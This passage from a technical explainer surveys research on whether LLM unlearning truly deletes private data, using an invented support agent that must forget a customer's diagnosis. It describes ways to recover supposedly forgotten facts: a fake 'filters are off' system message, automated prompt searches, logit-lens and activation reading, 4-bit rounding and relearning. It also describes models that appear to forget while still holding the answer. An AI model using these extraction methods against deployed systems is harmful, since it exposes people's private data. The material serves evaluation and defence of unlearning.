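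The tests might show asthma at 20% after 30 steps, with the agent still answering 95% of questions about colleagues correctly. The figures might be 5% and 91% after 60 steps, and 0.1% and 60% after 100 steps. The company would keep the copy from step 60 and accept the small loss of accuracy.

These tests have to cover knowledge close to the secret. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make a model forget 5% of TOFU, its answers about the other invented authors got worse first and fastest. Answers about real authors declined less, and general knowledge stayed almost unchanged. A standard benchmark could therefore show no damage even if the agent was losing knowledge related to the secret, such as who its colleagues are.

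### Requests that keep coming

The support agent will go back to learning every night, and other people will ask for deletions. Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, were the first to formalize this setting as a privacy problem. They knew of one earlier paper on a similar problem, which defined forgetting as performing as badly as possible on the forgotten task. They objected that unusually bad performance can itself reveal what the agent once learned.

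"Continual Learning and Private Unlearning" gives the example of a household robot that learns to help someone through a medical treatment. After recovering, the person wants all traces of the treatment gone before a friend visits. In the paper's formal version, the user gives the agent a series of tasks, each with an instruction to learn it permanently, learn it temporarily, or forget it. When told to forget a task, the agent must unlearn it exactly.

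Liu and colleagues meet this standard by making a separate copy of the model for each temporary task. The agent can then forget the task by deleting the copy, or retain it by training the main model to imitate the copy. They tested this on small image classifiers. They measured how much agents that had never learned a task differed from one another, then checked whether an agent that had forgotten the task differed from them by a similar amount. At least 92% of the differences fell within the normal range for agents that had never learned the task. For methods that kept everything in one model, none of the differences fell within that range on three of the four datasets.

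This would have been hard for the support company to use. Each copy of its agent takes up 16 gigabytes. The user also has to say in advance which tasks are temporary, and nobody knew on day 10 that Maria's ticket would have to be removed.

If the company instead edits the same weights for every request, the damage builds up. *FIT to Forget* (2026) used gradient ascent on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A single removal had little effect, but after 25 consecutive requests the model had lost much of what it was meant to keep. *MLUBench* (2026) reports a similar decline over only four rounds of gradient ascent or gradient difference, in models that handle images as well as text.

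*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) offers the explanation that deletion requests are often alike, so each one partly erases the targets of later ones. The later requests then apply more unlearning to knowledge that is already weakened. When the researchers compared series of requests with separate removals that achieved the same amount of forgetting, the series reduced the model's abilities more, and the gap grew with each request. The support company's requests would probably be alike too, since many would concern employees' or customers' personal details.

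Better methods reduce the damage, sometimes by forgetting less. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four unlearning requests in a row on a benchmark of news articles. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the score for retained knowledge fell by 37%. The loss was only 3% with an added term that keeps the activations for forgotten and retained texts apart, but forgetting became weaker with each request, while it became stronger with SimNPO alone. When the added term was set to less than a third of its strength, retained knowledge collapsed by the third request.

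Other results are more encouraging. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 TOFU questions in five rounds, with results close to retraining, and preserved much of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. *BLADE* (2026) stayed stable over four rounds in which its strongest competitor collapsed. But these series are short, and a company with many customers could receive that many requests in a week.

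Forgotten information can also re-emerge as later requests are processed, as *ICU-Bench* (2026) found in series of 100 requests. This is hard to prevent partly because a developer who has honoured a deletion request should no longer have the data to include in later rounds. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) restricts each update to directions that should barely affect earlier deletions. It reports that giving each request its own parameters isn't enough, because the parameters' effects still interfere with each other.

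Training on new logs could have the same effect as a new deletion, so the company should repeat its tests for Maria's diagnosis after each night's training. It can also handle deletion requests in batches, as *ICCU* (2026) assumes developers will, which means fewer edits but a longer wait for each person. Above all, it should start saving its nightly checkpoints and logs. It could then remove new secrets by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, and would need to edit the weights only for secrets the agent learned before day 40.

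## Testing without further training: questions, adversarial prompts, probes and compression

The company chose the edited agent from step 60, which is about as likely to name asthma for Maria as for employees whose health never appeared in the logs. Because the company used that measure to choose this copy, it needs other tests to find out whether the diagnosis is still in the weights.

As with the examiner who tried to guess the merger, a success shows that the secret remains, but a failure doesn't show that it is gone. Let θ be the edited weights, Y the diagnosis and T(θ) the result of a test, such as prompting the model or rounding its parameters. By a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality,

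I(T(θ); Y) ≤ I(θ; Y).

A test can reveal no more about the diagnosis than the weights contain, and it can reveal much less. This theorem holds only if the tester does not supply information about the diagnosis, a condition that some published tests break.

*Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines a secret's recoverability as the best result any recovery method could achieve. Real tests can come closer to that limit as testers gain access to more of the model, first its replies, then its probabilities and activations, and finally its weights.

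### Plain questions and the standard scores

The simplest test is to ask the agent what illness Maria has and compare its reply with the truth. Researchers often make this comparison with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Xu, Zhao and colleagues object that ROUGE-L treats all words alike. "Maria has been diagnosed with diabetes" shares five of its six words with "Maria has been diagnosed with asthma", so a reply that names the wrong illness can score 0.83.

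A model's score after unlearning should be compared with that of a model that never saw the data. When Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU without a tenth of its fictional authors, the model still scored 0.39 on questions about them, while a model trained on the full dataset scored 0.93. A model that scores 0.36 after unlearning may therefore have retained nothing about those authors.

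TOFU's truth ratio uses probabilities instead of replies:

R = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer),

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. If the agent gives the wrong illnesses 0.05 on average and the right one 0.5, R is 0.1. If it gives both 0.05, R is 1, and the agent no longer favors the truth.

To calculate forget quality, Maini and colleagues collect these ratios for all the forgotten questions from both the unlearned model and the retrained reference model. They then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so a score near 1 means the test detected no difference between the two sets of ratios. A third score, PrivLeak, compares the two models on a membership test. Zero is the best score, and scores further from zero in either direction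 are worse.

Forget quality is easy to misread because it is a p-value, which depends on the number of questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared four methods that edit weights with two that only change the prompt in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. The prompt-based methods were SPUL, which adds a few trained vectors to the prompt, and ICUL, which adds worked examples, including a wrong answer to the forgotten question. As the forget set grew from 40 questions to 400, forget quality fell from 0.27 to 0.001 for SPUL and from 0.41 to 0.006 for ICUL, while three of the four weight-editing methods stayed above 0.9.

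Gupta and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the prompt-based methods, but the larger question set also made the test much better at detecting any remaining mismatch. By the test's usual formula, a p-value of 0.27 from 40 questions means a gap of about 0.22 between the distributions, and 0.001 from 400 questions means a gap of about 0.14. SPUL may therefore have matched the reference model slightly better on the larger set. The weight-editing methods came closer to the reference model at every size, so the ranking still holds.

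A model can also do well on plain questions by refusing to answer them. Yu and colleagues trained one model to say "I don't know" to the questions it was supposed to forget. Its replies barely overlapped with the true answers, but it still gave those answers an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.12 for the reference model.

The company can't calculate forget quality or PrivLeak for Maria because it has no retrained reference model for her case. It can calculate both for the invented employee in its practice run, where the original day-40 agent serves as the reference. It would need many questions about the invented employee, since with only a few the test would detect only the largest differences.

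### Adversarial prompts

A user who wants the diagnosis will try more than one wording. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, took multiple-choice questions on subjects that two models had unlearned, then reworded them, translated them, or added five solved questions on another subject before them. In the most extreme case, translating computer security questions into Farsi raised a model's accuracy from 1% to 18%. This was below the 25% expected from random guessing because the model refused most of the questions. It got 47% of those it answered in Farsi right, about the same as its accuracy in English before unlearning.

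Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested a wider range of prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU, then made it forget two authors with NPO, SimNPO, RMU or AltPO, which lowers the probability of the true answer and raises that of a plausible alternative. They then asked the 40 questions about those authors in eight ways: directly, as a hypothetical, as multiple choice, as a text to complete, with a request for a step-by-step answer, through role-play, with a claim of academic authority, and with a fake system message saying that the model's filters were off.

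A second model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third, which Gupta and colleagues had fine-tuned on TOFU, gave each reply a leakage score from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU. The first three had forget quality scores of at least 0.919, and RMU had 0.765. The rate was 87.5% for the "unprotected base model", which the paper doesn't define but is presumably the fine-tuned model before unlearning.

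Taken at face value, unlearning had protected almost nothing. There are several reasons to doubt the percentages.

One weakness is the score threshold for counting a reply as a leak. A human annotator who did not know the automatic verdicts checked ten replies and agreed with seven of the verdicts. In one disagreement, a reply scored 0.739 and counted as a leak, although it said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer. The three RMU replies in the audit scored 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214, so a slightly different threshold would have changed their verdicts. The two higher-scoring replies counted as leaks, but one of them falsely described a novelist as an expert on computer programming. Another reply plainly revealed the fact but scored 0.190, so it did not count as a leak. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error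 rate.

Retrying makes false successes more common. If the judge wrongly passed one false answer in five, a model that knew nothing would be counted as leaking 67% of the time within five attempts. Gupta and colleagues report no score for a model that had never seen the two authors, so it is unclear how much of the 73 to 84% comes from false successes. The direct prompts, which did little more than ask for the full factual answer, succeeded 78 to 83% of the time. This suggests that lenient scoring may explain the gap between these results and the standard scores more than the design of the prompts does.

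Some of the answers would also have been easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a model unlearned with SimNPO revealed that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which the surname suggests.

But other replies can't be guesses. After a fake system message, the NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word training sentence about the influence of an author's parents. The AltPO model stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, also in the exact words of the training data. These replies are good evidence that NPO and AltPO left some facts in the weights, even if the overall rate is unreliable.

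Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without adversarial wording. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, or 3%, passed a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3. German had the highest rate, at 10%, and no replies in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese passed. These low rates are less reassuring than they seem, because a reply in Arabic would share hardly any words with an English reference answer even if it revealed the fact.

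### Searching for a prompt that works

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacking model to search for prompts by trial and error. The attacker writes 1,500 variations of a question, and a judge scores the replies. The attacker then revises each of the 20 most successful prompts 80 times. This continues for five rounds or until a prompt works, up to 4,220 prompts per question. The judge is much stricter than the one in the Massachusetts–Microsoft study. It requires the specific fact, and even replies that score around 0.8 do not count as leaks.

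The targets were 1-billion-parameter Llama models, each of which had unlearned 20 TOFU authors by one of seven methods. Plain questions recovered 0 to 5% of the answers, and the search recovered 8 to 60%. Much of this gain may come from the number of attempts, because recovery from the SimNPO model rose from 2% to 45% when Rybak and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies per question without refining the prompt.

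The table compares the four methods that appear in both studies. The first two columns of figures are from the Massachusetts–Microsoft study of a 3-billion-parameter model, and the last two are from REBEL.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovered by eight kinds of prompt | Recovered by plain questions | Recovered by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 4.8% | 36.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 2.0% | 60.0% |
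| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 1.5% | 30.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 0.3% | 16.5% |

RMU leaked the most in one study and the least in the other. The studies used different models, forget sets and judges, so these results don't show which study is right, but a developer who relied on only one of them could easily choose a poor method.

Rybak and colleagues found that the standard scores were no better at predicting how much their search would recover. On TOFU, SimNPO did slightly better than NPO on all three standard scores they used, yet the search recovered far more from the SimNPO model. On a benchmark of hazardous biology, the two methods had nearly equal scores, and the forgotten knowledge returned at a similar pace under further training, but the search succeeded on 60% of questions with NPO and 33% with SimNPO.

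REBEL is flawed because its attacking model sees the true answer. The model is instructed not to put the answer in the prompt, but in one of the paper's examples, the improved prompt for a question about where an author grew up mentions her upbringing in Karachi, the correct answer. The biology results have a further problem because an attack succeeds as soon as one wording makes the right option the most likely of four. A model with no knowledge might do that by chance when thousands of wordings are tried.

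The company could measure this effect by picking an employee whose health never appeared in the logs, assigning an illness at random, telling the attacking model that this is the truth, and running the search. Repeating this with fifty employees would show how often the search "recovers" something the agent never learned. One success with Maria means little if that happens for 15% of them, but is strong evidence if it never happens. A random API key needs no such control if the attacker doesn't know it, because the agent could not produce the key by luck.

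Passing a fixed list of prompts is much less informative. Yu and colleagues tried five categories of fixed prompts on an NPO model, and no reply exactly matched a forgotten answer. REBEL's search recovered 36% of the forgotten answers from an NPO model, though it used a smaller model and a looser definition of success.

### Reading the hidden layers

The company holds the weights, so it can also examine what the agent computes before it replies. A layer's activations are also called its hidden state, and the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by a matrix to get probabilities for the next word. A method called the logit lens multiplies an earlier layer's hidden state by the same matrix, which shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

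Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used this to recover deleted facts. They edited GPT-J, an open model, so that it gave a meaningless reply to a factual question. They then took the k most likely words at each of several layers, which gave a list of at most

B = k × (number of layers)

candidates. Four words from each of five layers would make 20. They counted an attack as successful if the true answer was on the list, since someone who can check 20 guesses at a password doesn't need the first to be right.

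A variant of the attack looked for words whose probability rose or fell sharply from one layer to the next. It found the deleted answer 38% of the time with 20 guesses and 18% of the time with one. The answer had often appeared in the middle layers and then vanished before the last one, which is the pattern suppression would produce. Rewording the question and sampling 20 replies, with no access to the hidden states, succeeded 29% of the time. The facts were ordinary ones with one-word answers, such as a country, so some of these successes may be guesswork.

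Training the model to give a specific false answer was the worst option. With that method, the true answer was among the 20 candidates more than 99% of the time on the same facts. This is another reason not to teach the agent a false diagnosis for Maria.

Patil and colleagues then tried to defend against their own attacks. One defence trained the model to keep the true answer out of the top candidates at the chosen layers. The attack it was built for then worked only 4% of the time, but the attack based on rises and falls in probability still worked 20% of the time. A better defence made the model's predictions as uncertain as possible at every chosen layer. This cut the success of both attacks to about 2%, but rewording the question still worked 28% of the time. Adding reworded questions to the edit didn't help unless the attacker used exactly the same rewordings. An edit tuned until one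 probe finds nothing may therefore still leave the secret open to other attacks.

The other common tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. A tester trains it on examples with known answers. To test for Maria's diagnosis, the company might train a probe on the hidden states for colleagues whose diagnoses the agent has learned, then apply it to the hidden states for Maria.

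If the probe finds nothing, the diagnosis may still be in the weights. A hidden state contains only what the model computed for one prompt, so it won't include a link between Maria and asthma that the prompt didn't trigger. Patil and colleagues also distinguish between deleting information from the weights and removing it from the representations of a given input. The hidden state may also contain the answer in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Suppose two of its numbers have the same sign when the answer is yes and opposite signs when it is no. Neither number alone would indicate the answer, and a linear probe would find no useful pattern, but the sign of their product would give the answer every time.

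The company can at least check that a probe works by running it on the unedited day-40 agent, which it still has and whose weights contain the diagnosis. If the probe can't detect asthma there, its failure to detect it in the edited agent is not evidence that the diagnosis was removed.

### Turning activations into words

With newer tools, testers have to guess less about where to look. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tester inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of some words and asks a question in ordinary language. The paper tested this on secret words that models had learned to hide, and on biographical facts that developers had fine-tuned into a model. The second case is close to Maria's. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that oracles can recover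 fine-tuned information even when it is absent from the text the model was reading.

Natural language autoencoders can be used without asking the model a question. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to include the information in the activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal things that Qwen3-8B, a model the same size as the support agent, can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone writing in English. The control was asking Qwen directly in 32 different ways.

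Activation oracles make mistakes that matter a great deal in a search for one secret. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness among the oracles' main faults. They also warn that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading, and so appear to find knowledge that was already in the prompt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles don't indicate how certain their answers are, and cites a test in which about half the answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows that fine-tuning can leave an oracle unable to report a particular concept.

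An oracle that says "asthma" for Maria might be guessing, and one that says nothing might have missed information the agent still holds. The company should ask the oracle the same question many times about Maria, for both the edited and unedited agents, and about several employees whose health was never in the logs. If "asthma" still comes up far more often for Maria than for the others in the edited agent, the edit has failed.

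A tester can also change activations while the model runs. Many edits, such as RMU, push the activations for questions about forgotten material in one direction. The tester can estimate that direction by taking the average activations over questions the agent refuses and subtracting the average over questions it answers. Removing this difference while the agent processes a question about Maria may bring the diagnosis back, particularly if the edit changed only one layer. The tester doesn't need the original weights or the diagnosis to do this. An edit spread over many layers should be harder to reverse this way, so failing to reverse it is again weak evidence about what the weights contain.

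### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

The last test is something many developers do anyway, to save memory. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. For a group of weights, the basic method is

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and Δ is the distance between neighboring values. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. The step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moved one weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both versions round to 0.3 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 0.319 and 0.331, and the change survives.

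Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that compressing a model by rounding its weights to lower precision can undo unlearning. At full precision, models trained with unlearning methods that also try to preserve other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to 4 bits, they kept 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

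One of their experiments used the Harry Potter books. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the original:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| After gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| After NPO with a retain penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |

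The last row is the control that the Massachusetts–Microsoft study lacked. Rounding did not help a model that had never seen the books, so the recovered text must have come from the unlearned models' weights. Rounding also adds no outside knowledge of the answer, so this is some of the clearest evidence that popular unlearning methods often suppress information instead of removing it. At full precision, both unlearned models scored slightly better than the retrained one, so a developer who looked only at this score would have thought the unlearning had worked.

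PrivLeak shows the same reversal. On a set of news articles, a model unlearned using NPO with ordinary training on the retain set scored +107, a large overcorrection. After 4-bit rounding, it scored −99.8, the same score as before unlearning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute compression's ability to undo unlearning to small weight updates. Unlearning usually runs at a low learning rate, and the retain term holds the weights near their old values, so most of them round to the same number as before. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that with gradient ascent and NPO, both combined with training on the retain set, only 0.7% and 0.9% of the updated weights, respectively, had moved by at least half a step, where a step is the gap between adjacent 4-bit values. A smaller move can still have an effect if the weight was already close to a rounding boundary. With a step of 0.1 and a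 move of 0.01, about one weight in ten would cross. Those weights change by a full step and the rest don't change at all, so the compressed model keeps only a crude version of the original edit.

The obvious remedy is a larger edit to the weights. SURE, a method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, raises the learning rate and updates only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. On the book data, it cut the 4-bit score for gradient ascent with a retain penalty from 75.6 to 16.4. The score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 51 to 36, and another combination lost almost all its accuracy on general factual questions.

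Later papers report better results. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation for the failure and unlearns through an adapter instead. *KUDA* (2026), which works on a model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, although 4-bit rounding made the model somewhat less capable. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights where small disturbances don't bring the forgotten text back, and reports less recovery with little loss of other knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also rounded the original and retrained models as controls, and again rounding made little difference to the retrained one. Recovery by rounding therefore seems to be a weakness of particular edits, which developers can fix. Fixing it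 shows only that the edit is large enough to survive rounding, and the secret may still be in the weights.

Strong forgetting at full precision does not protect against recovery after compression. *DurableUn* (2026) simulated 4-bit rounding on seven unlearning methods, using the TOFU benchmark. Gradient difference forgot best before rounding but was the most fragile afterwards. Its score on forgotten content rose about nineteenfold, probably partly because it started so low. *DurableUn* applied the rounding while the unlearning was still in a separate adapter, and found that a model behaved differently once the adapter was merged into the base weights.

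The support company should therefore test the agent in the exact form it plans to release, and also in 4-bit form even if it never plans to use that form, because anyone who steals the weights can round them. It should also round the unedited day-40 agent to check that the diagnosis survives rounding. Suppose the rounded unedited agent assigns a 75% probability to asthma for Maria, the rounded edited agent assigns 60%, and both assign about 5% for employees whose health was never in the logs. Then the edited weights still contained the diagnosis before rounding, and the company has to revise the edit.

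## Testing by further training: does the secret come back?

If the company revises the edit until the diagnosis no longer returns after rounding, it can then test the agent by training it further, which changes the weights far more than rounding does. In a relearning attack, a tester trains an unlearned model on material that doesn't contain the forgotten information, then checks whether the information returns. If the new material gives no clue to Maria's illness and the agent starts naming asthma anyway, the link between Maria and asthma must still have been in the weights.

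An older version of this test trains the model on the forgotten data and counts the steps until the model has relearned it. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how many steps would show that the information was gone. A method that only slows training down would also do well on this test. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, taught a very small language model one secret and edited the model in four ways. Training on the secret restored it in one to three steps. The unedited model took two steps, and the paper gives no count for a model that had never learned the secret, so it is hard to say how much of this was recovering the secret and how much was learning it afresh.

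### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by never training on the facts they test. They need a large group of facts that the model knows, none of which helps anyone guess another. The test works as follows:

1. The developer applies the unlearning method to all the facts.
2. The tester splits the facts at random into two sets, T and V.
3. The tester trains the unlearned model on T, with the true answers.
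4. The tester asks the model about V.

The model will know T again after this training whether the method hid the facts or removed them, so the test is whether it also recovers V. A method that hides facts probably hides T and V in much the same way, so training that undoes the hiding for T should also undo it for V. If the method removed the facts, relearning T should not help the model recover V.

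Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B, a model the same size as the support agent. They divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157 and used four groups as T and the fifth as V. One collection paired twentieth-century events with their years. Another came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with different subjects in T and V. For a third, they took questions about hazardous knowledge and removed overlapping items. They unlearned the facts as plain text but trained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method that blocked only one format would fail.

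They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other questions. Their measure was

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T).

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. With two of them, it was much lower for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is still 83% of the way from guessing to the original score.

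Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the questions about years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on other questions had fallen to 25%, but training on T still brought back much of V. By trying many learning rates and training lengths, they also overcame a method designed to resist fine-tuning. A tester who tries only one setting may therefore miss a secret that another setting would recover.

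Deeb and Roger warn that even a model that passes this test may still contain the information. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer. Training on T would then uncover the facts in T but not those in V.

### Related text and matching sentences

Further training can revive forgotten content even when the training text comes from outside the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this with harmless, loosely related text, a method they call benign relearning. In one experiment, they made a 7-billion-parameter model forget hazardous knowledge, then trained it on general background from public articles, after checking that this text didn't answer any of the test questions. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the average was 5.9 before unlearning, 1.0 after unlearning with NPO, and 5.1 after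 the new training.

Some of that rise may be due to restored fluency. Unlearning had left at least one of their models writing garbled text, and almost any ordinary training might have made its answers readable again. Restored fluency is a weaker explanation for the result of another of their experiments. They had a model memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the excerpt with gradient ascent, and then trained the model on general facts about the main characters. The model could again complete some passages word for word, even though the training facts contained no quotes from the excerpt.

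To see why this happens, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". As "Anthony" became more likely, so did "Mark", even though it wasn't in the new training data. Unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the association between them.

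Repetition in the original data made a large difference. Seventeen steps of training brought the pair back in every test when the data had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. This is mildly encouraging if the agent saw the secret in only one ticket.

Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning works better when the new text is related to the forgotten text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors, trained it further on one of two sets of questions, and tested whether it could give the authors' full names. The first set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but about different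 authors. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set brought back none of the names, while training on the second brought them back after a few updates.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by saying that unlearning acts mainly on the stock phrases. An answer such as "The full name of the author is ..." consists mostly of words that appear in many answers. They measured the loss on these shared words and on the names separately, and found that unlearning raised it much more on the shared words. Training on sentences of the same form restores the stock phrase, and the name then follows it, just as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

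Hu and colleagues' figures fit this explanation fairly well. Lists of women's names, which have the same form as the forgotten lists but different words, revived the pair in 20% of tests. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" revived it in only 9%, no better than gibberish. However, Yoon and colleagues' best evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark with unusually uniform questions. They also tried to explain earlier results on other benchmarks by sentence form, but the similarity scores they compared differed by only a few hundredths, too little to be strong evidence.

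As a remedy, they propose paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning so that no single sentence form dominates. With paraphrases and 50 steps of unlearning, none of the names returned. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

The support company has already done something similar by varying its questions about Maria and applying the loss only to the words that reveal her illness. Its edit may therefore hold up better than those in the experiments. But if other people's tickets mention a diagnosis in words much like Maria's, the agent's future logs will contain the kind of sentence that best revived forgotten names.

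### Training only on what the model was meant to keep

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found the same effect even when the new training included none of the forgotten material. They used image classifiers small enough to make training a reference model practical. They chose 500 atypical pictures of airplanes, which a model can label correctly only if it has memorized them. The reference model got about half of these right.

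Several unlearning methods also lowered the original model's accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, so by that measure they had succeeded. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, while the reference model stayed at about 50%.

The same test on typical airplanes revealed nothing, because the reference model recognised those without having seen them. Further training on pictures the model had never seen revived the forgotten ones less than further training on pictures from its original training. The methods that failed had also moved the weights only a short distance from where they started, which resembles the explanation for why rounding undoes unlearning in language models. But rounding did not bring the forgotten pictures back in these classifiers, so a model can pass the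 rounding test and fail this one.

The result is relevant to the support company because it plans to keep training its agent on ordinary logs, which are close to a retain set. But a language model with 8 billion parameters may not behave like a small image classifier.

### A model that never saw the secret

The airplane result is convincing largely because of the reference model, which never saw the secret. Further training can raise a test score even when a model has no memory of the secret. It can teach the format of the questions, make the model more likely to answer, or supply facts that help it guess. To rule these out, the tester gives the reference model the same training. If the reference model then produces the secret too, the training supplied it.

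Deeb and Roger ran this control on their invented birthdays. They trained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays on T, and its highest score on V across many settings was 31.2%. Because this was the best of many results, it is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing. They couldn't do the same for facts from pretraining, because every available model has read about the same history. For those facts, the conclusion depends on the argument that knowing the date of one event is almost no help in guessing the date of another.

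Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, used an even closer control. They taught a model the email addresses of Enron employees, then trained it on Wikipedia text until it could give only 42 of 100 test addresses. They had the model guess at addresses, kept the 50 guesses to which it assigned the highest probability, and trained an adapter on them. With the adapter attached, the model gave 63 of the 100 addresses. When they attached the same adapter to a model that had never seen the test addresses, its score stayed at 13.

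The 13 are addresses anyone could guess from the person's name. Without the second model, one could argue that the adapter had only taught the model to guess better. Li, Chen and colleagues also repeated the attack using guesses about people who appeared in neither the original training nor the test. Recovery still rose from 42% to 57%, and none of the true answers was among the guesses.

The support company no longer has its day-9 checkpoint, so it needs a control inside the same model. As in its earlier tests, it can compare Maria with employees whose health never appeared in the logs.

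### A version for a single secret

Deeb and Roger's test needs hundreds of facts, but the company has only one diagnosis to test. It can create the companion facts itself by planting canaries. The following procedure adapts their published test:

1. Take a copy of the unedited day-40 agent. Invent 100 employees, and give each an illness drawn at random from a list of twenty.
2. Write tickets about them in the style of Maria's ticket. Train the copy on these until it names their illnesses about as confidently as it names Maria's.
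3. Unlearn the 100 canaries and Maria's diagnosis together, using the method and settings the company plans to rely on.
4. Split the canaries at random into two halves, and train the copy on the true tickets for one half.
5. Ask about the other half and about Maria. As a control, also ask about 50 more invented employees who never appeared in any training.

The control group should score about 5%, since there are twenty illnesses to choose from. If the weights held nothing about the 50 untrained canaries, the model would get two or three right by luck, and it would get eight or more right in fewer than one in a hundred tests. If it got 20 right, the unlearning method would have failed. Maria's result matters most. If the probability of asthma rises from 5% to 60% for Maria and stays near 5% for the control group, her diagnosis was still in the weights.

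The same design works for the API key, with random keys as canaries. The tester should measure each key's exposure and check whether the model writes it out.

The company should first check that the test can detect a failure. It can train another copy only to refuse questions about the 101 illnesses, which almost certainly leaves the answers in the weights. If training that copy on half the canaries doesn't bring back the other half, the test is too weak to be useful.

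The procedure has several weaknesses, and Deeb and Roger did not test this version. The canaries are new, while the agent learned Maria's diagnosis thirty nights earlier and has trained on much else since. Some nights of ordinary training after step 2 would reduce this difference but not eliminate it. Unlearning 101 illnesses at once may also teach the model a general habit of not naming illnesses, which training on half the canaries would easily undo. An edit aimed at Maria alone might hide her diagnosis more narrowly, in a way that the same training would not undo.

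A clean result is also limited evidence. If none of 50 random keys comes back, the true recovery rate could still be around 6%. The test also evaluates a repeat of the edit rather than the agent the company plans to release, because the company made that agent without any canaries. It could instead release the agent from step 3 and attack only a copy of it, but its product would then contain traces of 100 fictional employees. Either way, it must delete the attacked copies, since any of them may be able to name Maria's illness again.

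### Who would do this training?

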